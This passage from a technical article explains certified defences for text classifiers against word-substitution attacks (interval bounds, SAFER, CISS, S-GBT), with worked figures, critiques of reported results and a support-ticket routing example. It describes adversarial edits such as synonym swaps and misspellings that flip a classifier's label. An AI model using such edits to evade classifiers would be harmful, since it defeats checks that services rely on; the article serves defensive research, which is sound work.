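The next layer uses these ranges as its inputs, and so on to the last layer. If the lowest possible score of the correct category is above the highest possible score of every other category, no permitted combination of substitutions can change the answer.

The ranges can be much too wide. Suppose a word has two possible embeddings, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a unit adds the coordinates. The sum is 1 either way. But the box also contains (0, 0) and (1, 1), so the calculated range runs from 0 to 2. Errors like this build up from layer to layer. Jia and colleagues therefore train the network to keep the ranges narrow by minimising

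(1 − κ) × ordinary loss + κ × highest possible loss,

where κ sets the weight of the worst case. They begin with small boxes and enlarge them during training.

They let an attacker replace any number of words in a film review, using mostly the same substitutes as the genetic attack by Alzantot and colleagues, so a typical review had 10^31 versions. The table shows results for a convolutional network. The genetic attack gives an upper limit on the network's true accuracy against all these versions, and the certificate gives a lower limit.

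| Training | Accuracy under genetic attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| With random substitutions added | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| With interval bounds | 75.0% | 74.2% |

Certified accuracy is the share of texts that the model classifies correctly and for which the proof succeeds. After training with interval bounds, it is less than one point below the accuracy measured under attack, so a better search for attacks could lower the measured accuracy very little. Training on random substitutions helped far less, because it can include only a tiny fraction of the possible combinations.

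This defence reduced ordinary accuracy from 89% to 81% and made each training epoch take two to four times as long. However, checking the certificates for 1,000 reviews took five seconds, while the genetic attack took more than three hours.

Treating all synonyms as one word can merge words with opposite meanings. When Jia and colleagues grouped every word with its neighbours, its neighbours' neighbours and so on, 19,122 of 50,000 words ended up in a single group, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

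### Random substitutions and a vote

BERT has too many layers for interval bounds to work. *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) can certify any classifier because it needs only the classifier's predictions. It makes many copies of a text, replacing every word at random with one from a set of up to 100 related words, and uses the most common prediction.

The proof depends on how much these sets overlap. If "charge" and "fee" have nearly the same set, then random copies of a ticket look much the same whichever word the sender used. Let q_i be the smallest overlap between the set for word i and the set for any of its permitted substitutes. However many words the attacker replaces, no category's share of the vote can change by more than

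Q = 1 − Π q_i.

The correct category could lose Q and its closest rival could gain Q, so the text is certified when the correct category leads by more than 2Q. With three editable words and overlaps of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.90, Q is about 0.19. A vote of 75% to 15% is enough, because the lead of 60 points exceeds 2Q, which is about 38 points. With ten words at 0.95, the lead would have to be above 80 points. Long texts can still qualify because many words belong to small groups of synonyms that share exactly the same set, so their overlap is 1 and they add nothing to Q.

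Ye and colleagues certified 87.35% of film reviews with BERT and 81.16% with a convolutional network, compared with 79.74% for interval bounds on the same type of network. They certified only 24.92% of Amazon reviews with the convolutional network, compared with 14.00% for interval bounds.

Larger sets make the vote steadier but also destroy more of the text. When the sets grew from 20 words to 1,000, the convolutional network's ordinary accuracy on film reviews fell from 88.5% to 67.5%, while its certified accuracy went from 65.6% to 65.1%. Certified accuracy was highest at the default of 100 words. Every ticket also needs many runs of the classifier, and because the service estimates the vote from a sample, the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong.

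Certified accuracy depends strongly on the list of permitted substitutions, and a high figure may reflect a short list. Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention*, tested several methods with the more demanding list that Jia and colleagues had used. SAFER with BERT then certified 69.20% of the film reviews instead of 87.35%, and interval bounds on a convolutional network certified 68.60%.

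Zhao and colleagues combined the two ideas in CISS. A shallow network with interval bounds turns the text into numbers, and CISS adds random noise to them before BERT classifies the result. Only the shallow network needs interval bounds, so they stay narrow. CISS certified 76.45% of the film reviews and 90.58% of a set of Yelp reviews. Certifying one text took about 30,000 random samples, which could be practical for an occasional audit but hardly for every incoming ticket.

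### Limiting slope and curvature

Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, train LSTMs and convolutional networks to respond gradually when a word's embedding changes. Let M_j be the largest possible slope of an output with respect to input number j, and T_jk the largest possible curvature with respect to inputs j and k. If an edit changes the inputs by δ, the output changes by at most

Σ M_j |δ_j| + ½ Σ T_jk |δ_j| |δ_k|.

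Training adds penalties for large values of M and T. An earlier method, GBM, limits only the slope.

M already limits the slope at every possible input, so the first sum is a valid limit by itself. Adding the second sum, which is positive, only loosens the guarantee. Penalising curvature may still produce a more robust network, but experiments have to show that.

According to the results table, the headline figure of 90.7% is accuracy under the particle-swarm attack on 1,000 Yahoo! Answers questions, in ten categories, that the network had already classified correctly. It is therefore a test result and not a proved guarantee, although it is called "certified robust accuracy". The network's accuracy on all unedited questions was only 63.3%, compared with 72.6% after ordinary training, so its accuracy after the attack is about 57% (63.3% × 90.7%).

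The comparison with GBM is also doubtful. GBM's accuracy was 72.8% on unedited questions and 67.3% under attack. Bouri and colleagues define accuracy under attack the same way for every method, but the other defences all score lower under attack than on clean text, as they would if the figures counted all questions. If they do, 92% of GBM's correct answers survived the attack, slightly more than with the new method.

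### Edits outside the list

The proof for the three-word ticket covers 132,651 versions but does not cover typos. If the sender misspells all three words and the model ignores them, the margin falls from 2.7 to 0, which is a tie. A tester can certify a weaker claim, that the category holds if the sender misspells at most two words and no misspelling produces another word in the vocabulary. In the worst case, the two misspellings remove 1.2 and 0.9 from the margin and leave 0.6.

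Ye and colleagues suggest a similar extension for neural models, adding an "unknown word" to every list, but leave it to future work. Jia and colleagues write that interval bounds could in principle handle typos, although each word has many more misspellings than synonyms. Neither proof covers inserting, deleting or reordering words.

A list can also be too broad. Human readers rejected many substitutions drawn from word embeddings, and a certificate is harmful if it covers one that changes the request. If the list for "charge" contains "refund", the proof requires the model's prediction to stay the same when one word replaces the other, even though the difference may decide which team should get the ticket. Staff who know the categories should therefore check the list for the most important words before anyone relies on the certificate.

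### Confidence thresholds and human review

A threshold stops an attack only if the edited ticket scores below it. In one of Asthana and colleagues' examples, a classifier labelled "the acting is amateurish" negative with a score of 0.637. Changing the last word to "amateirish" or "aateurish" switched the label to positive, with scores of 0.821 and 0.912 respectively. A service with a threshold of 0.80 would have sent the original to a person and accepted both misspelled versions.

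In the experiments on Jev, few wrong answers passed a minimum score of 0.8, while HotFlip usually fooled its network even when the wrong label had to score at least 0.9. Much of the difference probably comes from the model and from whether the search aimed for a high score, so a service can't rely on either result.

Training with interval bounds seems to make a network's confidence more useful. Jia and colleagues examined reviews that a network classified correctly until the genetic attack edited them. Before the attack, the network scored the correct category above 0.70 in 92% of these cases after ordinary training, but in only 14% after training with interval bounds. Given the accuracy figures, roughly 75% of all reviews were classified correctly with high confidence yet open to attack after ordinary training, compared with under 1% after training with interval bounds. However, these scores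 are for the unedited reviews, and a service receives only what the sender submits, which may already be edited.

A certificate can help with that problem. Suppose the list is symmetrical, so that it allows "fee" for "charge" and also "charge" for "fee". If the service certifies a ticket it receives, every version within the list gets the same category, including the sender's original wording. The category may still be wrong, but substitutions from the list didn't cause the mistake. The service could route certified tickets automatically and give the rest to staff. If tickets were certified at the same rate as the film reviews, at most 26% would need a person, slightly fewer than the 29.5% that Gupta's threshold of 0.60 sent to review. Gupta used IT tickets and a different model, so a service would have to measure the share on its own archive.
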